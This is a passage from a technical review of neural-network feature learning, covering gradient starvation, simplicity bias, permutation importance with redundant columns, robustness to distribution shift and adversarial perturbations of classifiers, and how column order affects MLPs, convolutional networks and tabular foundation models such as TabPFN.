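A row with a score of 0 has an influence of 0.5. Once a fast-learned feature has pushed the score to 4 on the correct side, the row's influence falls to 0.018, about 1/28 of what it was. If this happens in every row, a feature learned more slowly has almost no error left to reduce.

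*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for when frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues defined it more broadly, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, assuming, for simplicity, that the network's output is linear in its weights.

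They also demonstrated this with two curved, interlocking groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the groups were moved apart to leave a narrow gap, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a switch to Adam did not bring back the curved boundary.

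Pezeshki and colleagues restored it with spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the squared scores. The new penalty discourages very confident scores, so rows that the network already classifies correctly keep more of their influence. In the simplified theory, it completely removes the coupling between the features.

### How more data changes the choice

Later experiments show that networks don't always rely on the simplest feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties that earlier work had often mixed. Predictivity is how often a feature gives the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. They increased a feature's availability by scaling it up or repeating it across more inputs.

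An MLP trained on 3,200 rows could rely too heavily on a feature that was right 85 percent of the time over one that was right 90 percent of the time, if the less accurate feature was 64 times as large in the input. Linear models showed almost no such bias. This fits the derivation above, because the two features were correlated but sometimes disagreed, so the data could correct the larger one's initial advantage. One nonlinear hidden layer was enough to create a bias, and more layers increased it. In images of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, a ResNet-18 also relied more on the larger object's colour, even when that colour was less reliable.

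Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predicted how the choice changes with the number of rows. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe a rule, plus the bits needed to encode each label given that rule's predictions. A complex rule takes over from a simple one when the number of rows reaches

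N = (extra bits for the complex rule) / (bits it saves per row)

If the complex rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.2 bits per row, the switch comes at 10,000 rows. Marty and colleagues estimated a rule's description length by training a network that could use only the relevant feature and adding up the network's excess error on new rows as it learned. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

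Each test image contained a handwritten digit, and whether that digit was below or above five determined the label before the researchers added noise. Colour was an easier but less reliable clue to the label. A small watermark was a reliable clue, but using it required the network to memorise many random patterns. In separate experiments, networks moved from using colour to using digit shape, and from digit shape to the watermark, as the number of training images grew. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, but the networks shifted gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

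If two features are equally predictive, the complex one saves nothing per row, so no amount of data makes it worth using. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' results for features that were all perfectly predictive. For their 95 percent feature, the formula predicts that the network will switch to the slabs once there are enough rows, so their result may hold only below that number. The formula also assumes that training can find the better rule.

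Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, found that the amount of training data played a similar role when all the features were nonlinear. Each feature was a block of bits, and the parity of half the bits matched the label with a chosen probability. One feature had 8 bits and matched the label 85 percent of the time, while the other had 6 to 12 bits and matched it 50 to 100 percent of the time. With at least 80,000 training rows, both an MLP and a transformer learned to use the better feature in every combination of size and match rate.

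A harder dataset had one feature that was always right and five short ones that were each right 60 percent of the time. If the short ones err independently, their majority vote is right only 68 percent of the time. With 8,000 rows, both networks fitted nearly all the training labels but mostly failed to use the perfect feature once it had 10 or more bits. Drawing fresh rows for every training step helped the MLP but often made the transformer worse, because it could no longer memorise rows and also failed to learn the long parity. So a network can miss the best feature even with unlimited data if training is too slow to find it.

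### Does the optimiser matter?

Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam is more resistant to simplicity bias than gradient descent. They studied two-layer networks on data where one coordinate separates the classes fairly well and a second adds information in a nonlinear way. They proved that gradient descent aligns every hidden unit with the first coordinate, which gives a straight boundary. A simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, also learns to use the second coordinate, because a small gradient moves a weight as far as a large one. In their experiments, Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent on six benchmarks with misleading correlations.

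Changing the optimiser doesn't always help. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) repeated the digit-and-photograph test with a four-layer MLP. Swapping the digits between classes while keeping the labels made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the photographs changed nothing. Muon, a newer optimiser that gives more weight to less prominent directions in the gradient, did not make the network use the photographs either. The evidence for Adam's advantage is therefore stronger for particular tasks than in general.

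Yunis got the MLP to use the photographs by blocking what earlier training had learned. After each round, Yunis identified the three strongest input directions in each weight matrix, then trained a new network that could not use them. In later rounds, swapping the photographs raised the error above 70 percent. The networks' ordinary validation error also rose, since they had lost access to the easier signal. On a larger image task, a group of networks trained this way did hardly better than a group whose networks differed only in their random starting weights.

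### Five hundred features of varying reliability

Many tables have features that range from very reliable to nearly useless. Arpit, Xiong and Socher (2019), in *Predicting with High Correlation Features*, built a synthetic dataset like this with 500 features and a label y of 1 or −1. Feature i equals y with probability p_i and −y otherwise, plus a little noise. They drew each p_i uniformly between 0 and 1 and kept it fixed for all rows.

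A feature with p = 0.95 agrees with the label 95 percent of the time. One with p = 0.05 is just as useful once its sign is flipped, and one with p = 0.5 is irrelevant. The features' errors are independent, so no feature is a copy of another. About 50 of them are at least 95 percent reliable in one direction or the other, and together these determine the label almost completely, so the weak features add very little.

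Arpit and colleagues trained a linear model and an MLP with three hidden layers on 15,000 rows, using squared error on the labels 1 and −1. They measured each model's reliance on a feature by its sensitivity, which is the average change in the output for a small change in that feature. They then added a penalty on the variance within each class, applied to the output of the linear model and to the first hidden layer of the MLP.

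The penalty mainly affects weak features because they vary most among rows with the same label. Ignoring the small added noise, a feature's variance within a class is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for p = 0.5 and 0.19 for p = 0.95. As Arpit and colleagues strengthened the penalty, sensitivity fell to nearly zero for all features except those with p close to 0 or 1. The effect was sharper in the MLP than in the linear model.

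For the linear model, the penalty probably works by changing the course of training more than its end point. Setting aside weight decay, which was tiny here, the exact minimum has weights proportional to

(2p − 1) / (4p(1 − p) + noise variance)

at every penalty strength. The penalty only shrinks them all by the same factor. A feature with p = 0.95 would get about 23 times the weight of one with p = 0.6, with or without it. But Arpit and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with Adam, which at first moves all weights at about the same speed. At their learning rate, and starting from zero, about four steps would be enough for 500 nearly equal weights to reproduce the label closely. After that, the prediction error gives only a faint signal for separating strong features from weak ones, and the penalty strengthens it.

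A feature with p = 0.6 is evidence, and the best predictor for data of the same kind gives it a small weight, so suppressing weak features isn't an improvement in itself. Arpit and colleagues wanted to remove them because they assumed that weakly correlated features are the most likely to change in later data.

### Why permutation importance misleads

Permutation importance is a common way to measure how much a network relies on a feature. The tester shuffles that feature's values across the test rows, without retraining the network, and records how much accuracy drops. When several features carry the same important signal, the drop can be small for each of them, because the others still supply it.

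Suppose that x and z are independent standard normal values, and the label is 1 when x + 0.8·z is positive. The table contains x twice, as columns A and B, and z once, as column C. A linear classifier that splits the weight evenly has the score 0.5·A + 0.5·B + 0.8·C and is always right. Shuffling gives these results:

| Shuffled columns | Accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
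| A alone | 81.4% | 18.6 |
| B alone | 81.4% | 18.6 |
| C alone | 70.9% | 29.1 |
| A and B together | 62.8% | 37.2 |

Although x matters more than z to both the label and the classifier, testing one column at a time makes C look like the most important feature and A and B look clearly weaker. More copies make the problem worse. If the table contained x ten times, shuffling any one copy would cause a drop of only about 3 points, and a tester who kept only columns with a drop of at least 5 points would discard all ten.

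The scores also depend on how training happened to divide the weight between A and B. A classifier with the score A + 0.8·C makes the same predictions on every real row, but shuffling A now causes a drop of 37.2 points and shuffling B causes none. Removing a column and retraining doesn't solve the problem either. Both A and B would get an importance of exactly zero, because the new classifier could use the remaining copy.

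Touwen, Bucur and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Learning the mechanisms of network growth*, where they used a classifier made of decision trees to identify which of nine mathematical models had generated a growing network of links, such as citations between papers. The classifier was about 98 percent accurate, yet the permutation scores of its top features added up to far less than 1. The researchers concluded that the scores were uninformative, because whenever they shuffled one feature, others supplied similar information.

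Shuffling redundant features as a group solves this problem, as in the last row of the table. All columns in the group need the same row permutation, as in the positive control described earlier. With separate permutations, the two random values partly cancel, and the drop would be 34.5 points instead of 37.2. Shah and colleagues' randomised accuracy is also a group test, so it could show that the networks did not use any of the 249 slab coordinates. Shuffling those coordinates one at a time could not have ruled out that the networks used them, because the intact coordinates might have compensated for the shuffled one.

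Testers know the groups of redundant features in a synthetic dataset because the procedure that generates the data defines them, but they have to find the groups in a real table. A list of strongly correlated pairs can miss groups whose columns are only weakly correlated, such as the columns that encode a car's colour.

A group score shows how much a model relies on the shared information, but not which column supplies it. A tester can find out by making the columns disagree, as Yunis did by swapping only the digits or only the photographs. Exact copies never disagree in training, so the model's response when they do in a test depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and the scale of the columns.

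## When does redundancy make a classifier less robust?

Redundant features give a classifier the same information from several sources. If one source becomes unreliable after training, the others may keep the classifier's output correct. But a change in any feature the classifier uses can also affect its output. Redundancy can therefore help or hurt under distribution shift, when the data a model receives after training differs from its training data.

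### One faulty copy out of four

Suppose a table contains four identical copies of x, and the label is 1 when x is positive. One classifier averages the copies, and another uses only one of them. Both are always right. Then a software update flips the sign of one column. The average becomes

(x + x + x − x) / 4 = x/2

which still has the right sign, so the averaging classifier makes no mistakes. The single-copy classifier gets every row wrong if the update flipped the column it uses, and no rows wrong otherwise.

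This protection works only if no copy contributes half or more of the score. In the earlier example, where one column was three times as large as the other, gradient descent gave the larger column 90 percent of the score, so flipping that column would make every answer wrong.

Averaging also helps only if the copies fail independently. If each column has an independent 5 percent chance of flipping, the single-copy classifier is wrong 5 percent of the time. The averaging classifier is wrong only if at least three of the four columns flip, about 0.05 percent of the time. Exactly two columns flip about 1.4 percent of the time, which leaves a score of zero and no basis for an answer. A fault in the sensor that supplies all four columns makes both classifiers fail.

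Averaging does worse against very large errors. If one column gets stuck at 10 and x is standard normal, the average is positive unless x is below −3.3. The averaging classifier therefore outputs 1 on almost every row, whichever column is stuck, and its accuracy falls to 50 percent. The single-copy classifier has this problem only if the column it uses is stuck.

### Ten thousand weak features

Small changes to the input can do far more damage when a classifier combines many weak features. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed a simple model of this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in, say, 95 percent of rows and −y in the rest. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean η·y and standard deviation 1.

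Let there be d = 10,000 weak features, with η = 0.04. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.6 percent of the time. Their average has mean 0.04·y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign matches the label with probability Φ(4), or more than 99.99 percent.

Shifting every weak feature by 0.08 against the label changes the mean of their average to −0.04·y, and the average then has the wrong sign more than 99.99 percent of the time. This shift is small compared with each feature's noise. It can't flip the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95 percent accuracy.

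Each weak feature has its own noise, so none is a copy of another or strictly redundant. But the classifier could easily do without many of them, since any 5,000 would still give 99.8 percent accuracy.

Averaging makes the noise 100 times smaller but doesn't shrink a coordinated shift. If each weak feature moved by 0.08 in a random direction, the average would typically move by only 0.0008, and accuracy would hardly change. Identical copies of the strong feature wouldn't cause the problem either, because moving every copy by 0.08 moves their average by 0.08, the same as with a single copy, which is far too little to turn 1 into −1.

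Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid the trade-off in this model. They consider an adversary, a hypothetical opponent who can change every feature by up to a fixed amount ε. If ε is at least 2η and a classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

p·δ / (1 − p)

where p is the strong feature's accuracy. For p = 0.95, this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99 percent ordinary accuracy gets at most 19 percent of rows right under attack.

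This happens because the strong feature is wrong in 5 percent of ordinary rows. To classify those rows correctly, the classifier has to follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. An adversary can create the same disagreement in the 95 percent of rows where the strong feature is right. So for every additional ordinary row the classifier gets right, it gets 19 more wrong under attack. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution itself.

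### Fragility without redundancy

Irrelevant features can make a classifier fragile in much the same way. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) demonstrated both cases with linear features of truck and frog photographs. Combining many weak, fragile features produced a useful but fragile feature, and so did mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one.

The averaging classifier from the section on irrelevant features shows how large the effect can be. It was 96 percent accurate with 10,000 features and 10,000 rows. Each irrelevant feature had a weight of about 0.01, but the absolute weights add up to about 80. Moving every feature by 0.1 in the worst direction therefore shifts the score by about 8, twice the average signal of 4, and accuracy falls to about 3 percent. If small coordinated changes break a network, a tester can't conclude that redundancy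 is the cause without knowing each feature's role.

### Fine detail in photographs

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) looked for such fragile features in image networks. They measured a network's margin, the length of the smallest change to an input that changes the network's answer. They allowed changes only in chosen directions to find which directions the network used, since a small margin in a direction means that the answer depends strongly on it.

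The first test of the method used randomly rotated synthetic data with 100 dimensions, where only one direction separated the two classes and the other 99 contained noise. An MLP with ten hidden layers, trained on 10,000 rows, reached 100 percent test accuracy. Its median margin was 2.50 along the informative direction and 12.36 when the search could use all 99 noise directions.

The network was therefore much less sensitive to the noise, but not completely insensitive. A logistic regression on the same data was less sensitive than the deep network, with a median margin of 38.3 in the noise directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed that even a linear classifier has a finite margin in those directions, because of chance correlations in the training rows.

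For images, they used the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies describe fine detail. On the MNIST digits and on ImageNet, a large photo collection, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, margins were fairly even across frequencies, which suggests that the networks used the whole spectrum.

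The architecture alone could have caused this pattern, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of margins largely reversed too. The margins therefore depended on where the data held useful information.

### A failure in one direction only

They then made a filtered version of CIFAR-10 by keeping only a 16 × 16 block of low frequencies out of the full 32 × 32. The filtered images look almost the same to a person. The table shows test accuracy for three networks trained on each version.

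| Network | Trained on originals, tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on filtered | Trained on filtered, tested on originals | Trained on filtered, tested on filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.4% | 85.16% | 84.81% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% | 85.47% | 84.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% | 89.67% | 88.51% |

Networks trained on the original images did badly on images with the high frequencies filtered out, while networks trained on the filtered images did about equally well on both. This difference comes from the networks' margins. The networks trained on the originals relied on high frequencies, so removing those frequencies changed many of their answers. The networks trained on filtered images had very large margins at those frequencies, so adding fine detail back made little difference to their answers.

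*Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a short workshop version, calls the high frequencies redundant. This is only approximately true, because networks trained without them lost 3 to 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original images. Networks trained with them depended on them far more than that small loss would suggest.

Correlation between features doesn't always cause such failures. In *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) studied regression problems in which the target is a simple function of one feature plus a complex function of another. In the best case, their bound on the test error depends only on how much the complex feature's distribution shifts, even if the two features were correlated in training. In their experiments, neural networks were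 also more resilient to shifts in simple features than in complex ones.

But these guarantees hold only if the relationship between features and target stays the same. They weaken as the new data contain more inputs that were rare in training, and they don't cover inputs that were absent from it, such as images without any fine detail or rows in which one copy has flipped. Even when the relationship between inputs and labels is fixed, a model can still pick up misleading features if the training data are biased only in their inputs, as Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*.

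### Breaking the links between columns

Columns can also stop agreeing with each other while each one, viewed alone, looks normal. Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*, developed a test for this called the Random Distribution Shuffle Attack. For each row, it works as follows:

1. Choose a fixed number of features at random.
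2. Replace each one with a value drawn independently from that feature's distribution over the whole dataset.
3. Run the classifier on the altered row, and stop if its answer has changed.
4. Otherwise draw new values, up to 100 times.

In the hospital table, this could give a patient who weighs 60 kilograms a weight of 220 pounds. Both values are plausible and both columns keep roughly their usual distributions, but the two weights no longer describe the same person.

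Flek and colleagues ran the attack on networks for six tasks: two in particle physics and one each in weather forecasting, digit recognition, recognising human activity from phone sensors and predicting deaths in intensive care. On every task, shuffling more features raised the fooling ratio, the share of correctly classified rows whose classification the attack changed. On the physics tasks, the attack hardly changed the distributions of individual features. Shuffling every feature removed the correlations between them.

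A high fooling ratio does not necessarily mean the classifier is bad. If the attack replaces only the weight in pounds, a changed answer is probably a mistake, because the patient's true label stays the same. But if it replaces both weights and the blood pressure, the row describes a different patient, and the new answer may be right. Repeated draws also raise the ratio. If one draw has a 5 percent chance of changing the answer, 100 independent draws have a 99.4 percent chance of changing it at least once.

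A synthetic dataset avoids this difficulty because the tester can shuffle only the redundant columns. The informative columns still determine the label, so if shuffling changes a correct answer, the new answer is wrong.

Checking correlations doesn't catch every harmful change either. *Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to preserve both the distribution of each feature and the linear correlations between pairs. Physicists routinely compare these quantities to check whether simulated collisions match real ones. The attack uses the network's gradient to find input changes that increase its error, then picks the ones that disturb the distributions and correlations least. It changed 89 percent of a network's answers on a 30-feature task, distinguishing Higgs boson events from background, and 67.5 percent on an 87-feature task, identifying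 the particles behind sprays of debris called jets.

The correlations did change, by up to about a fifth of the correlation matrix's overall size. The attack also limits how much the dataset changes as a whole, but not how much any single row changes, so some altered rows may belong to the other class. Still, the result shows that two datasets can look alike in the usual comparisons while a network classifies them very differently. Bechtle and colleagues also trained a second network to recognise altered rows, and its accuracy was much better than chance. The altered rows must therefore have differed from ordinary ones in relationships more complicated than pairwise correlations.

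### Removing the fragile information

The simplest remedy is to delete the features that make the classifier less robust. On CIFAR-10, filtering out the high frequencies lowered the DenseNet's accuracy on the original images by 3.4 points. Training it first on the originals and then briefly on filtered images reduced accuracy by only 2.2 points, and also made it insensitive to the high frequencies.

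Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, removing all but the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. With few enough pixels, this ordinarily trained classifier was more robust than one trained specifically to resist attacks. Adding the weaker pixels back raised its ordinary accuracy and lowered its robustness, as their model predicts.

To remove fragile features, you have to know which ones they are, and filters can't isolate every kind of redundant information. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues say that an object's position, colour and lighting, for example, would need other methods.

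*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* reaches a similar conclusion from theory.

The 2026 paper shows that, in the models it analyses, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from the non-robust features. It leaves open how to replace those features without losing accuracy.

### Changing the training data instead

Data augmentation keeps all the features and adds altered examples to the training set. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expect adding high-frequency noise to the CIFAR-10 training images to make networks about as insensitive to fine detail as filtering does. They did not test this, and they think it would take many more passes through the data and a lot of tuning.

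Adversarial training is a more targeted version. It repeatedly finds the most damaging small change to each training row and trains on the changed row. For a linear classifier, an adversary who can move each feature by ε can lower the score on the correct side by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training against this adversary works much like an L1 penalty. In the model with 10,000 weak features, each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.04 to that score on average, but the adversary can subtract 0.08, so the best weight is zero. The resulting classifier uses only the strong feature and is right 95 percent of the time, with or without the attack.

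On real images, how much adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy depends on the data and on the size of the changes allowed to each pixel. Tsipras and colleagues found that on MNIST, with the smallest changes they tried (up to a tenth of each pixel's range), it raised accuracy under attack from 29.45 to 95.05 percent without lowering ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, it raised accuracy under attack from 0.08 to 57.79 percent but lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.20 to 86.54 percent. With few training images, adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy, especially on MNIST, but this benefit disappeared as the training set grew.

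The effects of adversarial training can also be hard to predict. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, it changed the training images mostly at low frequencies, yet the classifier's margins grew most at high frequencies.

Flek and colleagues cut each training set to between 0.5 and 25 percent of its original size, doubled it by adding their shuffled rows, and retrained the network.

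The largest reduction was in one of the physics tasks, from 200,000 rows to 1,000. ROC-AUC on ordinary test data rose on four of the six tasks. On that physics task and on weather forecasting, almost every augmentation method tested, including two standard generators of synthetic tables, made the results worse.

Those two networks had the fewest inputs, 8 and 21, so shuffling a few features may have destroyed more of the information about the label and left more rows mislabelled. Flek and colleagues suggest that the gains on the other tasks came from making the networks rely more on correlations. But they measured performance on unaltered test rows, so the gains could also come from more varied training data.

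Bechtle and colleagues measured robustness after retraining by attacking each network with altered rows made for other networks of the same design. On the Higgs task, adversarial training reduced the fooling ratio from about 70 percent to about 20 percent, or 15 percent with the best training round for each network. Filtering out suspicious rows with the detector network reduced it to between 5 and 8 percent. Both methods take extra computation, and the detector also has to run on every new row. Training on the altered rows also improved ordinary performance by about one point of ROC-AUC when only 5,000 training rows were available.

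Retraining only the last layer of a network takes less computation and leaves the inputs unchanged. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found that image networks that rely on misleading backgrounds often still learn the features of the object itself. On standard tests, retraining the last layer matched or beat methods that need much more computation, and for large ImageNet networks it took minutes on a single graphics processor. The retraining data need to include enough images where the background suggests the wrong class, since otherwise the network could learn to rely on the background again.

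### When removal discards a backup

Deleting three of the four copies in the opening example would leave accuracy on ordinary data unchanged, but it would raise the chance of failure from a flipped column to 5 percent, about the same as for the single-copy classifier. Removing redundant features makes sense if they are more likely to change than the ones that remain, or if all of them would fail together anyway. It is a poor choice if they fail independently and the classifier uses them.

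In one experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, a network lost such a backup. They trained a DenseNet on two filtered versions of CIFAR-10 together, one with only low frequencies and one with only high frequencies. It scored 86.59 percent on the low-frequency images and 57.29 percent on the high-frequency ones. After 30 more passes through the low-frequency images alone, it scored 87.81 percent on those images but 10.01 percent, roughly chance, on the high-frequency ones.

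However, a network does not always learn to use redundant information as a backup. A ResNet-18 trained on MNIST digits without their low frequencies reached 98.71 percent accuracy on such images, so the high frequencies alone are nearly sufficient. But the same kind of network trained on the original digits scored only 15.73 percent when the low frequencies were missing. It had not learned to rely on the high frequencies instead, so removing them from its training data would have taken away little protection against losing the low ones.

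Making the redundant copies of a feature disagree during training can encourage a network to use all of them. Suppose that each of the four copies flips independently in 5 percent of the training rows. All four are then equally reliable, and for a linear classifier with a standard convex loss, equal weights are at least as good as any other split. Tsipras and colleagues use the same symmetry argument to show that their weak features receive equal weights. But the tester has to guess which faults will occur, and training on flipped copies gives no protection against a copy that gets stuck at 10.

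Features that don't improve a prediction's accuracy can still help with decisions based on it. In synthetic experiments, *Causality and Robust Optimization* (2020) compared two sets of features for a program that chooses a strategy by optimising a predicted outcome. The larger set included redundant features and gave less accurate predictions, especially with little data. But the redundant features let the program distinguish stable strategies from risky ones.

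## When does the order of the input features change the predictions?

Reordering a table's columns consistently leaves the task unchanged but may change a model's predictions. For an MLP trained from scratch, a new column order has the same effect on average as a new random seed. Convolutional networks can lose much more accuracy because they combine adjacent inputs. Most pretrained tabular models change a small share of their predictions, and language models given a table as text can change many more.

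### Why an MLP has no preferred order

An MLP's first layer computes W·x, where x is a row of features and W is a matrix with one column of weights per feature. Let P be a permutation matrix, which puts the features in a new order. Moving the columns of W in the same way turns W into W·Pᵀ, and the new product is

(W·Pᵀ)(P·x) = W·x

because Pᵀ undoes P. The later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the output is identical.

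For the row (1.2, 0.9, −0.4) and a unit with weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), the weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.18 − 0.04 = 0.38. If the last column and its weight both move to the front, the row becomes (−0.4, 1.2, 0.9), the weights become (0.1, 0.5, −0.2), and the sum is still 0.38.

Training preserves this match. The gradient for W on one row of data is δ·xᵀ, where δ holds one number per unit and depends only on the units' outputs and the later layers. With reordered features, the gradient is δ·(P·x)ᵀ = (δ·xᵀ)·Pᵀ, which is the old gradient with its columns moved. The two networks therefore remain reordered copies after every step. This also holds for Adam, L1 penalties and uniformly distributed starting weights. All three break rotation invariance because a rotation mixes weights together, whereas a reordering only moves each weight and its gradient history to a new place.

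If the starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution, W is as likely as W·Pᵀ, the same matrix with its columns reordered. The trained networks therefore have the same distribution of predictions, and the same average accuracy over seeds, for any order of the input columns.

The guarantee doesn't apply to a single seed, because restarting from the same seed gives the reordered features different starting weights. In the example, applying the old weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) to the reordered row would give a sum of −0.35 instead of 0.38. The guarantee also fails if the columns start out unequal, for instance because some weights come from an earlier network.

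### Shuffled pixels

A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A 3 × 3 kernel combines a pixel with its eight neighbours and uses the same nine weights at every position. The argument for MLPs does not apply to convolutional networks, because rearranging nine shared weights cannot compensate for moving a pixel to the far side of the image.

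In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019), Ivan measured how much performance two networks lose when an image's pixels are shuffled. The first was a smaller relative of VGG16, a standard convolutional design, and the second was an MLP made of the first network's last layers. Ivan trained both on ordinary images, then on shuffled ones. Ivan shuffled every training and test image in the same way.

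| Dataset | Convolutional, ordinary | Convolutional, shuffled | MLP, ordinary | MLP, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network fell from above the MLP to slightly below it. Its accuracy was still far above the 10 percent expected from guessing, because every pixel kept its relationship with the label. MNIST digits sit in the centre of the image, so a pixel's position is informative by itself. Objects in CIFAR-10 appear in different places, which probably explains why accuracy fell so much more there when the network could no longer reuse a local pattern anywhere in the image.

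Milder shuffles also lower accuracy. When Ivan cut the CIFAR-10 images into a 4 × 4 grid and rearranged the patches without shuffling the pixels inside them, accuracy fell considerably. In another test, each pixel swapped places with a random pixel within a set distance. Accuracy dropped quickly as the distance grew, until it matched the result for a full shuffle.

Kernels that covered a wider area recovered a little of the lost accuracy. Ivan replaced the stack of convolutional layers with two dilated layers, whose kernels have gaps between their weights. Each 4 × 4 kernel spanned 13 × 13 pixels, and accuracy on the shuffled photographs rose to 62 percent.

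The MLP's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by only 0.14 points between the two versions, but its accuracy on birds fell by 6.9 points and its accuracy on frogs rose by 4. A new seed can also cause shifts like these, so they don't contradict the proof. However, a tester who compares only overall accuracy could miss many changed predictions.

### Correlated columns, together and apart

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually related, but the columns of a table are not usually arranged so that related ones are adjacent, so a convolutional network's performance can depend on where the correlated columns are. *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. Each example was a grid of 22 measurements at 20 points in time, which the network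 had to classify as normal operation or one of ten faults. Fourteen pairs of measurements had correlations above 0.7.

Li and colleagues compared an order that kept highly correlated measurements close together with one that separated them. They tried an ordinary convolutional network, a dilated one, and a dilated one that first grouped similar measurements into two clusters.

| Network | Correlated columns together | Correlated columns apart | Difference |
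|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 91.3% | 85.8% | 5.5 points |
| Dilated convolution | 94.0% | 91.8% | 2.2 points |
| Clustering, then dilated convolution | 96.4% | 96.0% | 0.4 points |

Correlation matters here because the useful information may come from comparing two columns. Suppose two sensors normally report almost the same temperature, and a fault makes them disagree slightly. Only the difference between their readings reveals the fault. If the sensors are in neighbouring rows of the grid, a kernel with weights of 1 and −1 computes that difference in the first layer. If ten other rows separate them, a network with three-row kernels needs six layers before any unit depends on both. A fully connected layer at the end can also combine them, but the earlier layers may already have blurred this small difference. Order matters much less when each column provides separate evidence.

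A test with random column orders could easily miss this problem. In a random order of 22 columns, two particular columns are neighbours only one time in 11, so most comparisons would be between two orders that both keep them apart. A synthetic dataset lets the tester place the related columns side by side in one version and far apart in the other.

The clustering step protects the network differently from dilation. It depends on the correlations rather than the incoming order, so it rearranges almost any version of the table into roughly the same two groups. Li and colleagues call the result order-invariant, though the accuracies still differed by 0.4 points. A strict sorting rule without ties would make the invariance exact by producing the same order every time, though not necessarily a good one.

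### Is TabPFN permutation invariant?

A pretrained model's weights are already fixed when it receives a table, so it always applies the same weights to whichever column comes first. Averaging over starting weights therefore can't make its predictions independent of column order. Either the architecture has to provide this invariance, or the model has to learn it approximately in pretraining.

TabPFN is invariant to the order of its rows but not its columns, although some papers call it permutation invariant. The first version has a fixed matrix with separate weights for each column position. In TabPFN v2, column order determines which two columns share a token and which vector the model adds to that token, and the preprocessing also runs in column order. Biloš and colleagues list TabPFN v2 as invariant to row order by design and not invariant to column order.

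The two tested TabICL versions depend on column order because they use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each column's vector by an angle set by the column's position. The attention between two columns therefore depends on how far apart they are. TabICL v2 also groups neighbouring columns, treating the last column as a neighbour of the first. Mitra, another tabular foundation model, uses neither RoPE nor column grouping. It treats every column identically, so a consistent reordering affects its predictions only through rounding errors. In tests on 48 datasets, its predicted class stayed the same at least 99.5 percent of the time.

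### How much do predictions move?

Biloš and colleagues ran each of the other models 15 times per dataset, with five random seeds and three column orders per seed. They then subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest.

| Model | Median spread | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 2.67 points | 8.02 points |
| TabICL v1 | 2.38 points | 8.00 points |
| TabICL v2 | 1.54 points | 5.33 points |

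They attribute these spreads to column order, but their seeds also determined which rows went into the test set. TabPFN's largest spread came from a dataset about faults in printing cylinders, where 108 of the 540 rows were used for testing. At an accuracy of about 73 percent, five random test sets of that size would typically give a spread of around 9 points even if the column order stayed the same. The 8-point figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the effect of order than as a measurement of it.

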